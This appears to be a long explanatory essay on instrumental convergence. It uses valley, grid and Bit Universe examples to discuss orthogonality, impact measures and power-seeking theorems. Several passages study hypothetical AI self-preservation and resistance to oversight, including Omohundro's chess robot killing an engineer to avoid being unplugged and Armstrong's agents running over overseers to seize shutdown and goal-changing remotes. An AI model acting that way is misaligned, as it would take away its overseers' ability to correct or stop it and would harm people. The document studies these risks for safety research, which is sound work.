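# Do agents with different values change the same environment in different ways?

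## The question and how it is posed formally

Decision theory explains an agent's actions by what it believes, what it can do and what it wants. Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and abilities, start in identical environments and differ only in what they want. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how different the two environments will become. Much of the debate concerns artificial agents, whose goals need not resemble any human's.

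Suppose two empty valleys are identical, each with iron ore, a stream and some forest. An agent in the first valley wants as many paperclips as possible. An agent in the second has the same skills and information but wants as many staples as possible. Both products are short pieces of bent steel wire, so both agents have reason to mine the ore, make charcoal, build a furnace and draw wire. The valleys might look the same until the last step, when the first agent sets up a press for clips and the second a press for staples. But they could also differ from the first morning, perhaps because staples need a finer wire and the second agent mines a different seam to make it.

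"The same" can mean that the agents take the same actions, that the valleys pass through the same intermediate states, or that the valleys end in the same final state. If the agents would do the same thing in every situation, their valleys can differ only by luck, since everything else about them is alike. But the valleys can also end in the same state after different actions or different intermediate states. One agent might dig from the north and the other from the south and leave the same pit, or a flood might scour both valleys bare after decades in which they looked nothing alike.

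### States, policies and utilities

The usual model for such cases is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the effect of an action on a half-dug mine doesn't depend on who dug the mine or why. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the environment by its states, actions and transition function, then attaches different reward functions to it. This suits the valleys, which share everything except the reward.

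A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state, for instance "if there is wire, run the press". An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Suppose the valley holds enough scrap wire to make one box of paperclips today, digging would yield three boxes in ten days, and the agent has time for only one of these. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three boxes are worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05 boxes today, so the agent digs. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth about 0.32, so it uses the scrap. Two agents that both value only paperclips can therefore act differently because one is more patient, so a fair comparison of values has to give both agents the same discount factor.

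A utility function can replace a reward function when we want to score whole outcomes instead of single states. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow models an agent's desires as a function that assigns a real number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that better satisfy those desires. The paperclip agent's function, u₁, equals the number of clips in the valley, and the staple agent's function, u₂, equals the number of staples. An agent unsure of the outcome picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Doubling every number in u₁ doesn't change any of the agent's choices, so an agent that gives each clip two points has the same values as one that gives it one.

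The first agent's final goal is paperclips, which it wants for their own sake. The mine is an instrumental goal for both agents, because it helps each to get something else. The distinction lies in the agent's reasons, and nobody can see it by looking at the valley, because an agent that wanted mines for their own sake would dig one too.

### Whether intelligence leaves values open

All this assumes that two equally capable agents can want different things. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this assumption the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal. If intelligence fixed values instead, the question about the valleys would be trivial, because two equally capable agents could not have different values to compare.

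Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and holds that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold true beliefs about what is worth doing, and that those beliefs would move it to act. David Hume's view that belief never moves anyone without a desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom's claim does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming them. Its mind might also be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

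Bostrom treats an example of Derek Parfit's in the same way. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony on a future Tuesday to avoid a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but argues that the man could still be a superb planner. He argues similarly that an agent could be excellent at choosing means to its ends and yet lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp objective moral facts.

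That answer relies partly on a narrow sense of "intelligence". Someone who thinks full rationality includes knowing what is worth wanting can accept every step of the argument and still believe that fully rational agents would agree in their values. The narrow sense is enough for the valleys example, because the two agents only need to be equally good at mining and metalwork.

Bostrom cautions that a very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated motives, and that a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. Neither caveat matters much for agents that value clips or staples. He also says that the thesis is about what is possible, and that giving a machine some chosen goal may be hard in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can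 exist in our universe, some as theoretical constructions and some as physically possible machines. Comparing agents with different values only requires that such agents be possible. How likely various values are is a separate question. Gallow concedes that one might expect a machine trained for a task to want to perform that task more than any of the countless other things it could want.

### The value swap and how to measure its effect

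A value swap replaces an agent's u₁ with u₂ and keeps everything else the same: the starting state, the available actions, the laws of the valley, and the agent's skill, beliefs about its surroundings and discount factor. Gallow similarly fixes a decision and then asks which desires would make each act rational.

It is hard to change an agent's values and nothing else. If the agent knows its own values, at least one belief must change too, its belief about what it wants. Other people are a bigger problem. Bostrom points out that they may perceive an agent's goals and treat it accordingly, or may have preferences about what those goals are. A trader who liked clip-makers and despised staple-makers would respond to the values themselves, before either agent had acted. In a strict swap, others therefore cannot know the agent's goals until its actions reveal them.

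To measure the effect, compare the probabilities of each state of the valley at a time t under the two sets of values. The total variation distance is half the sum of the gaps:

D_t = ½ Σ_s |P(s at t, given u₁) − P(s at t, given u₂)|

D_t runs from 0, where the two forecasts are identical, to 1, where no state is possible under both. Suppose a visitor sees one of the valleys at time t, knows both sets of probabilities, and beforehand thinks either agent is equally likely to be in charge. The visitor's best guess about which agent is in charge will be right with probability (1 + D_t)/2.

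The valley has three possible states: a coil of wire, a heap of clips and a heap of staples. Both agents start with the wire. Each day that the wire remains, the agent runs its press, which works with probability 0.8 and otherwise jams, leaving the wire unchanged. A finished heap stays as it is.

| Day | Wire, under either agent | Clips under u₁ | Staples under u₂ | D_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
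| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

On day 1 the gaps are 0 for wire, 0.8 for clips and 0.8 for staples. They add up to 1.6, and half of that is 0.8, so the visitor would guess right nine times in ten. If the agents first spent thirty days digging identically, D_t would stay at zero for those days and then climb as before. Those thirty days are the common phase, the period in which agents with different values make the same changes to their environment.

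D_t can be zero even if both agents have flattened the valley, so measuring how much an agent has changed it requires another comparison, such as with the valley's starting state or with a valley that has no agent. D_t also does not distinguish a different sequence of changes from the same sequence delayed. If the staple agent did everything the paperclip agent did, but a day later, the valleys would pass through the same states and D_t could still be large.

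*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a similar measure to compare a world in which an AI is switched on with one in which it is not. One option it considers is to take the largest single gap in probability instead of half the sum of the gaps. The two measures are equal in the three-state valley, but they can differ greatly when there are many possible outcomes. If each agent could leave its valley in any of a thousand equally likely states, and the two agents had no possible states in common, the largest gap would be 0.001 while D_t would be 1. The sum is therefore the better guide to whether the valleys differ at all.

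Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. So whenever an agent has a choice between such acts, replacing its values with some others would lead it to change the environment differently. Finding one pair of agents that differ in this way therefore settles little. Researchers disagree about how common such replacements are among all the values an agent might have, and how soon their effects appear.

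### What counts as a difference

D_t depends on how the state is defined. Armstrong and Levinstein note that everything an agent does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that these changes compound over time. In a complete physical description, the two valleys would differ before any work began, because the agents' memories hold different goals. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore sort worlds into cells by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds in the same cell as equal. They leave out variables too closely tied to what is being tested, like the AI's own electricity use. In the valley example, this means excluding the agents' internals from the state. A state description can also be too coarse. If it counts clips and staples together as "small steel goods", D_t in the example is always zero.

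D_t can exclude differences that nobody could have predicted. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They do not want to count this as a large impact, since any trivial event could have done the same, so they count only effects that could have been predicted beforehand. If D_t follows the same rule and nobody can foresee whether clips or staples bring more storms, the forecasts of storms are the same in both valleys and add nothing to the distance.

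Even a sensible list of states doesn't show how much each change matters. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of ways to measure an AI's effect on the world, describe an AI whose actions unbalance the Earth very slightly, but enough to shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be a trivial change by comparison. They conclude that a useful measure has to include what people care about.

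*Reframing Impact*, a series of illustrated posts by Alex Turner, gives the example of XYZ, a robot from the planet Pebblia that morally values collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which are worthless to XYZ. The physical change is the same for XYZ and a human visitor, but XYZ has lost everything that mattered to it, while the human would just find one kind of stone in place of another. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) argues that impact depends on an agent's values and its situation. For example, a traffic jam is a disaster for late commuters but doesn't matter to anyone else. Some events do affect almost everybody. If the sun exploded, nearly any agent on Earth would be worse off, whatever its values, though an alien near a distant star could be unaffected.

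Let V_u(s) be the most that an agent with values u can expect to achieve from state s. The agent's loss from a change from s to s′ is then V_u(s) − V_u(s′). Naiff and Goel show that several published measures are built from differences of this kind, taken over a whole set of reward functions. In the valleys, a landslide that crushes a clip press is a large loss for the paperclip agent but would be no loss for the staple agent. If one agent's digging adds a one-in-a-hundred chance of burying its whole valley, that chance adds only 0.01 to D_t, even though the agent could lose everything.

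Turner's own conclusion is stronger. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues that impact is not primarily about the state of the world, since jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state vastly without any loss to anyone. One reader replied that measuring human losses requires a detailed understanding of human values, whereas a change of state looks easier to calculate. Another doubted that jumbling the stars is a big change, because any useful agent's picture of the world already gives little weight to things that make no difference to it. Turner is right about what makes an event a big deal, but D_t measures whether two valleys differ, not whether anyone minds. We can therefore calculate it without first deciding whose losses count, provided we declare the list of states in advance.

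The two measures again give different results if the landslide buries the mine instead of the press. Losing the mine leaves both agents worse off, so both have a reason to shore up the tunnels, although neither wants a mine for its own sake.

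## The case that different values call for the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a few reasons for acting, like the valley agents' reason to shore up their tunnels, apply to nearly every goal. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to try to improve themselves, guard their goals, protect themselves from harm and gather resources, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies, which he called drives.

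### From a chess robot to a general thesis

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates the argument with a robot whose utility function counts only the games of chess it wins against good players. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so plans in which it stays switched on score higher, whether or not it fears death. If it expects an engineer to keep trying to unplug it, a plan that includes killing him scores higher still, because the utility function has no penalty for murder. The robot also resists any attempt to make it value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It seeks money for chess books and tutors, and it tries to find a better search algorithm early because it would benefit from the discovery in every later game.

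The same argument applies to a robot whose goal is to make paperclips rather than to play chess. It would make no paperclips if it were unplugged, and fewer if its goal were changed to making staples. Money would also help it, since money can buy wire as easily as chess books.

Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. By his definition, attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different goals and circumstances, and these things are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". But something that would help an agent may not be worth pursuing. A bigger furnace that appeared overnight would help both valley agents, but if building one takes a month, an agent in a hurry may do better without it. Gallow objects to the step from useful to pursued, and Bostrom himself attaches conditions to each of the five items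 on his list: survival, goal preservation, better cognition, technology and resources.

An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to survive, because it can then keep working on that goal. An agent that wanted only to make one paperclip by nightfall would have no such reason to survive past nightfall. Bostrom adds that software can copy itself, so for a software agent the survival of its goal may matter more than the survival of any particular body.

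An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal, since it is more likely to promote that goal later if it still has it. Both writers allow exceptions. Omohundro suggests that a very poor agent might accept a marketer's money in return for promoting his products, and that a defeated agent might give up part of its goal to escape destruction. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, credits Carl Shulman with a case from game theory, in which an agent deters its rivals by acquiring, and letting them see, a desire for revenge even when taking it would hurt the agent. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade with it, and one that deletes a bulky part of its utility function because it never expects to need it. In all these cases the agent judges the change by the goals it already has. The valley agents would be protecting different goals, so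 the similarity between their valleys would be in the locks and backup copies.

Better reasoning and more information usually improve an agent's choices. Omohundro goes further and expects self-improving agents to end up maximising expected utility. He imagines a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better by the traveller's own standards. Rivals could exploit flaws like this by offering bets that the agent willingly accepts and is certain to lose. Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such rivals loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and that thinking uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock and no longer needs to swim.

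In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh separate a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could end up with Omohundro's drives, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain but argue that the strong one relies on assumptions Omohundro doesn't defend. For example, an agent that doesn't yet maximise a utility function might think it dangerous to start, because a maximiser will sacrifice anything its function leaves out for the smallest gain. They also cite humans as counterexamples, since many people avoid becoming more rational or reject high-powered careers. One reader replied that a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is only trading a means for an end, just as people who spend their savings on trips to Tahiti still had a reason to earn the money. This reply seems right, and it supports the claim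 that rationality is useful to such people, but not the prediction that they will pursue it.

Technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same inputs, although what counts as an improvement depends on the agent's goals. The Luddite handloom weavers, for example, may have had good reasons to oppose mechanised looms that made their skills obsolete. Resources supply more inputs, and Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal could want them without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them could use more resources to count them again and again. Each count adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent will keep counting if it can get the resources without giving anything up and has no better use for them.

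The argument depends on resources being easy to acquire. Bostrom imagines an agent that needs to build and launch only one self-replicating spacecraft, and he says that agents without such technology may often find expansion not worth the effort. Some final goals also count directly against expansion. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and one that wants to be as unintelligent as possible.

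None of this predicts particular actions. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* argues that someone who doesn't know whether an agent wants paperclips or diamonds can still expect it to gather matter, energy and computing power. An observer of the valleys could similarly expect both agents to look for energy. But one might dam the stream while the other burned the forest, which would make D_t large. D_t could still be zero if the declared list of states recorded only how much energy each agent had stored. Bostrom's thesis supports this coarser kind of similarity, and he says that an agent might pursue a convergent goal in ways that wouldn't occur to us.

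### Four agents and a grid of boxes

In *Toy model*, Armstrong puts agents with different goals into a small grid with some boxes and one flagged square, and asks whether they want the same things. Two overseers, both called A, want exactly one box on the flagged square. An agent called B earns a reward for every box it pushes there, and each box disappears on arrival to make room for the next. In an earlier version with one overseer, a sufficiently rational B ran the overseer over and then pushed in the boxes one by one.

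One overseer carries a remote control that can switch off any B-type agent, and the other carries a remote that can replace a B-type agent's goal with that of another agent. Any agent that runs over an overseer gets that overseer's remote. The grid also contains winged shoes, which make the wearer much faster, and a crystal ball, which helps its owner predict what the others will do. In Armstrong's scheme, the shoes represent resources and the ball represents self-improvement and rationality. If an agent seizes a remote that works only on itself and never presses the button, it is protecting itself or its goal.

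Armstrong then compares four agents, including a pair of exact opposites, B and B−.

| Agent | What it wants | Why it might run over an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| B | As many boxes on the flag as possible | The overseers want to stop after one box |
| B− | The exact opposite of what B wants | The overseers might move boxes to the flag, or build an agent that would |
| BA | Exactly one box on the flag, as the overseers do | They might switch it off before it has finished, or cause a second box to arrive afterwards |
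| BA# | As many overseers safe as possible | The overseers might take risks, such as building a B, and killing one could save the other |

B and B− both want the shoes and the ball if these make it easier to get rid of the overseers. B would also want the shoes if it had to move the boxes by a deadline. So despite their opposite values, both agents start by chasing the overseers with the same equipment. Once the overseers are gone, B starts pushing boxes, while B− leaves them where they are. If the overseers could neither move boxes nor build anything, B− would have no reason to chase them, and the two agents could differ from the first move.

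Armstrong calls these results "only mildly supportive" of convergence, because the agents' behavior depends so much on the situation. BA, for instance, has little reason to attack overseers who fully understand what is going on, unless it can do so at no risk. Armstrong expects much stronger convergence in richer environments. In his second version, all four agents are present at once, and the overseers occasionally press buttons at random. B, B− and BA now all want to kill both overseers and take the remotes, using any shoes or crystal ball they can find. They would want a remote even if it worked only on themselves, although none of them values its own survival. BA# would kill one overseer, even though this goes against its purpose, and use the captured remote to shut down or change the other agents.

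Armstrong reasons in words rather than solving the game, and he admits that negotiation among several agents is hard to model. He also chose objects that would be useful to almost anyone on the grid, so it is unsurprising that the agents want them. Still, the example shows that opposite goals can call for the same first steps, at least where someone else can interfere with both.

### A model of regions and resources

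Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, replaced such examples with theorems. They divide the universe into n regions. Region i has a state s_i, and at every step the agent chooses an action a_i for each region. A transition function then gives the region's next state:

next s_i = T_i(a_i, s_i)

The agent's action in one region can affect other regions only through a shared pool of resources. At each step the agent divides some or all of its pool among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each region then returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set it received. The next pool consists of everything the regions return plus everything the agent held back. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

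Suppose the first valley has two regions, a yard and a forest. The agent sends an axe to the forest and gets back the axe and a load of logs, which it can burn in the yard the next day. A resource in this model can also be a technique or a machine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by making all the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

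A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations, ending when the agent halts. Its value is the utility of the final state, added up region by region:

U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n)

The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if U_i is the same for every state of that region. For example, the paperclip agent is indifferent to the forest if a standing forest and a field of stumps add the same amount to its total.

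A null action produces no new resources, so the region returns at most what it received. Carving initials on a tree is a null action, but felling the tree is non-null. A cheap lunch is a sequence of actions in one region where every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one produces something new. Cutting logs is a cheap lunch if the axe comes back undamaged. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start, like picking up fallen branches by hand. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle or has already sent to the cheap lunch's region.

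Their Lemma 1 is that an indifferent agent loses nothing by harvesting. Suppose the agent's plan has only null actions in the forest, and a compatible cheap lunch exists there. The agent can change the plan to eat the lunch and otherwise act as before. We need to check that the new plan never runs short of resources and that it scores as well as the old one.

The two plans start with the same pool on the first day. If the new plan's pool contains everything in the old plan's pool on a given day, the agent can send the same resources to every other region as before. It also has what the lunch requires, because the old plan either left those resources idle or sent them to the forest. The forest returns at most what it received under the old plan, and at least what the lunch used under the new one. The new pool therefore contains everything in the old pool on the next day too, and, by repeating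 the argument, on every day of the plan. All the other regions go through the same states as before. The forest may end up in a different state, but the agent doesn't care about that, so the two plans have equal value.

It follows that if some optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in the forest, then at least one optimal strategy includes harvesting there. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so a free lunch in the forest guarantees such a strategy whatever the agent wants in the other regions. But the agent could still choose an equally good strategy that leaves the forest standing.

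The second theorem gives conditions under which the agent must harvest. Let u be the best total the agent can achieve outside the forest without any resources from it. Suppose a cheap lunch in the forest supplies, in time, what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u. Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the forest. This is because the forest itself adds the same constant to every plan's total, so the harvesting plan, which scores more than u elsewhere, beats any plan without harvesting, which scores at most u there.

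The conclusion also holds for an agent that cares a little about the forest. In the third theorem, Δ is the difference in utility between the forest's best and worst states, so the agent can lose at most Δ by harvesting. If the harvested resources allow a total utility above u + Δ elsewhere, every optimal strategy includes harvesting.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They conclude that most agents will have strong incentives to gather resources in this way. They don't prove that this is true of most agents, because the theorems apply only to utility functions that meet certain conditions, and they don't count how many do. Turner, Smith and colleagues address that question for Markov decision processes.

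### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region is a row of m cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step the agent may burn one cell per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, with each region's count multiplied by a weight of zero or more.

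Suppose there are two regions of four cells. The home region has weight 1 and starts as 0000, and the neighbouring region has weight 0 and starts as 1111. If the agent leaves the neighbouring region alone, it has to burn cells at home to make any flips. The best it can do is burn two and flip two, for a total of 2. If it burns all four of the neighbour's cells instead, it can flip all four cells at home, for a total of 4. Since u is 2 and the harvesting plan scores 4, every optimal strategy burns cells in the neighbouring region.

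Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if an agent has no interest in one region, cares about all the others, and those others start with at least m 0s between them, then every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the cells in the region of no interest. Suppose the agent stopped with two of those cells unburned. If a 0 remained in another region, the agent could do better by burning one of the two to flip it. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one cell in a region it cares about, because burning the other m − 2 cells in the region of no interest couldn't have provided m flips. It would have done better to spare that cell, burn one of the two leftover cells instead, and use the other to turn the spared cell into a 1 if necessary.

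If the neighbouring region has a weight of 0.3, leaving it as 1111 adds 1.2 to the agent's total, so the agent gets 3.2 by sparing the region and 4 by burning it. With a weight of 0.6, sparing it gives 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, so the agent leaves it alone. This is an exception to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that the agent never leaves such a region alone, whatever its values, because the region already looks exactly as the agent wants. Their claim is right about regions that don't. If a region with positive weight still had two 0s, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other, so no optimal strategy leaves more than one 0 there.

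The weights also determine what the agent uses as fuel. It may burn a 1 in a low-weight region to create a 1 in a high-weight one. But if a third region contains a 0, the agent may do better to burn that 0 and keep the 1 in the first region, even though the third region has a higher weight than the first.

We can swap values in the same universe by comparing an agent that wants 1s at home with one that wants 0s. Let the home region start as 0011 and set the neighbour's weight back to 0. Each agent needs two flips and can get the energy for them by burning two of the neighbour's cells. Neither has any energy at the start, so both can begin by burning the same cell. At the next step, each flips a home cell that the other would have kept. Home ends as 1111 for the first agent and 0000 for the second, while the neighbouring region may look the same in both cases.

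If home had started as 0000, the agent that wants 0s would already have had everything it wanted. Extra energy could not have raised its total, so the second theorem would not apply to it, and it might have done nothing. Even in this simple world, whether two agents want the same resource depends on how far each is from its goal.

### What the theorems assume

Lemma 1 assumes that the forest affects other regions only through the resources it supplies. In a real valley, clearing the forest could fill the stream with silt and ruin the yard, so even an agent that cared nothing for trees would have a reason to keep them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that physics has no such boundaries between regions. The model also assumes that an agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from each region. An agent that wanted the two banks of the stream to match would not fit the model, because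 the value of each bank would depend on the state of the other.

The definition of a cheap lunch assumes away most of the drawbacks of harvesting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they mean it to cover projects that eventually return the resources they use, such as solar panels, but their formal definition requires each action to return at least what it used. A panel that absorbs energy on the first day and returns it over a year therefore doesn't qualify. Transitions are also certain, so there is no risk of losing the axe.

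The resources an action uses matter most when the agent has better uses for them elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave the Earth alone because space contains so much more energy. They reply that the agent could take both, and that the Earth is worth harvesting unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. By their figures, each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about a hundred million joules in plants and other living matter. Their reply is correct for an agent that can act everywhere at once, like the one in their model. But an agent with a limited number of workers gives up something in space for every worker it keeps on Earth. Workers can be treated as a resource in the model, but then the cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's best plan only if that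 plan leaves some workers idle.

The model's assumptions exclude some of the most likely counterexamples to convergence. Only the final state counts towards utility, and the agent decides when to stop, so a plan loses no value by being long. The theorems therefore don't cover an impatient agent, which might use the scrap wire it has and never open a mine. They also don't cover an agent that objects to felling trees even if the forest would grow back before the end. An agent that wants to use as few resources as possible is outside the model too, because the resource pool isn't part of the state that its utility function scores.

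The agent in the model is also separate from its environment and always finds the best strategy. It cannot die or become more intelligent unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all its useful actions if some region enters a certain state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such rules ad hoc. Their theorems formally support Omohundro's claim about resources, but give much less support to his claims about survival and self-improvement.

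Benson-Tilsen and Soares model other agents only as part of the regions, and assume that the agent can predict what they will do. They therefore expect an agent to trade with its neighbours as long as trade brings in more than force would. Armstrong thinks that competition makes agents more alike, while Bostrom warns that rivals of similar strength could remove the reason to expand, because others may already have secured everything a latecomer could reach. The two views fit different cases. Armstrong's overseers are weak and carry remotes worth stealing, so every strong agent has a reason to attack them. If the overseers were as fast as B and could run it over in return, B might do better to push one box to the flag and stop.

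## Theorems about what most reward functions favour

Turner and colleagues study how many sets of values favour the same means, a question Benson-Tilsen and Soares left open. They vary only the reward function of a Markov decision process and ask whether one action is optimal for more reward functions than another. Their theorems apply to environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows the current state and acts optimally.

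### Six ways to value three outcomes

In the video game Pac-Man, the player's character eats pellets and fruit in a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the game to one decision. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him immediately. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either an apple or a cherry. The usual score doesn't count, so an agent could value any of the three outcomes most, including death.

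Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them.

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six assignments favour going right, because each assignment that favours left can be turned into two that favour right by swapping death's utility with the apple's or the cherry's. In the top row, death, the apple and the cherry are worth 10, 5 and 0. Swapping death's utility with the apple's gives 5, 10, 0, and swapping it with the cherry's gives 0, 5, 10. The same two swaps turn 10, 0, 5 into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. The four resulting assignments are all different.

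An orbit is the set of all assignments we can make by rearranging the same numbers. When Turner and colleagues claim that most reward functions favour B over A, they mean that in every orbit at least as many reward functions strictly favour B as strictly favour A. Ties count for neither side. If the utilities were 10, 10 and 0, the orbit would have only three members. One would favour going right, and in the other two death would tie with a fruit. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a result that holds in every orbit covers all of them.

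With n kinds of fruit instead of two, and a different utility for each outcome, death has the highest utility in one of every n + 1 assignments. The other n/(n + 1) favour going right, which is 90% for nine fruits and 99% for ninety-nine. If going left also offers a choice of outcomes, the guaranteed share depends on how many separate copies of the left-hand set fit into the right-hand set. Two copies of a two-outcome set fit into a five-outcome set, so at least two-thirds of every orbit favours going right or is indifferent. If all seven utilities differ, the exact share is 5/7, or about 71%.

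The 2021 theorems showed only that at least half of the reward functions in each orbit favour the choice with more options, counting ties. Turner and colleagues conjectured that if one choice offers 500 times as many options as another, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour it, and Turner and Tadepalli proved this. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner sums this up by saying that the more power is at stake, the larger the proportion of settings that lead an agent to seek it.

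All these proportions depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose Pac-Man could choose any of ten moments to walk into the ghost, and we listed each as a separate outcome with its own utility. Going left would then lead to ten outcomes and going right to two, so five-sixths of the assignments would favour going left. An agent that cares about the exact moment of Pac-Man's death seems odd, but many differences between game screens are just as trivial. Anyone who uses the theorems has to decide which differences an agent might care about.

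### Power as average optimal value

Turner and colleagues connect these counts to power, which they treat as the ability to achieve a range of goals. There are other definitions, including the philosopher Christian Tarsney's, but theirs is an average. Let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest expected total reward available from state s to an agent with reward function R and discount factor γ. For a distribution D of reward functions, they define

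POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't do anything about that reward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total of all later rewards into a reward per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a state it can never leave gets the same reward forever, so POWER is the average reward, ½. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, it can pick the better of two random rewards, and POWER is ⅔. If the agent must always return immediately from the other state, it can collect that state's reward only every other step. POWER is then (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.61 when γ is 0.5.

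A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a move it can easily undo. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. For a valley agent with a discount factor of 0.99, walking from the stream to the mine, or back, changes its POWER by at most 0.01, but permanently burying the mine could change it much more.

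POWER also depends on D. If we were sure that the agent wanted only to be dead, D would assign a reward of 1 to death and 0 to every other state, and death would have as much POWER as any state could. So Turner and colleagues again compare states across whole orbits, by rearranging which states get which rewards in D. Death can't rank above surviving in this comparison if surviving lets the agent choose among at least as many lasting outcomes.

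An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have more POWER on average, but this doesn't always make it the better choice. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go north-east, which gives access to two final outcomes, or north, which gives access to the same two and one more. With uniform random rewards and a discount factor approaching 1, the northern state has POWER ¾ and the north-eastern one has ⅔. Yet north is optimal with probability only ⅓, because for most reward functions it is a detour, and an agent that already knows what it wants gains nothing from options it won't take.

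### Symmetry and the discount factor

One of the main theorems holds for every discount factor from 0 to 1 but requires a very close match between the agent's options. A future is a record of the total discounted time that the agent spends in each state under a given policy. Suppose we can turn every future available after action A into a future available after action B by swapping the names of some states in pairs. Then B is optimal for at least as many members of every orbit as A is, provided the agent can enter the states beyond the fork only by taking one of these actions there. B also tends to lead to more POWER, provided the agent can't return to the fork after taking A.

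An agent in a valley might have to cross one of two bridges, and whichever one it crosses will collapse behind it. The workshops on the two sides are identical except that the eastern one has an extra press. Anything the agent could do in the west has an exact counterpart in the east at the same time, so most reward functions favour crossing east, however impatient the agent is.

The match fails if one option takes longer. Suppose an agent can either dam the stream, which turns the valley into a permanent lake on the first day, or open a mine on the first day and turn it into a permanent clip works or staple works on the second. No renaming of states turns the lake into either works, because the lake starts on the first day and the works start only after a day in the mine.

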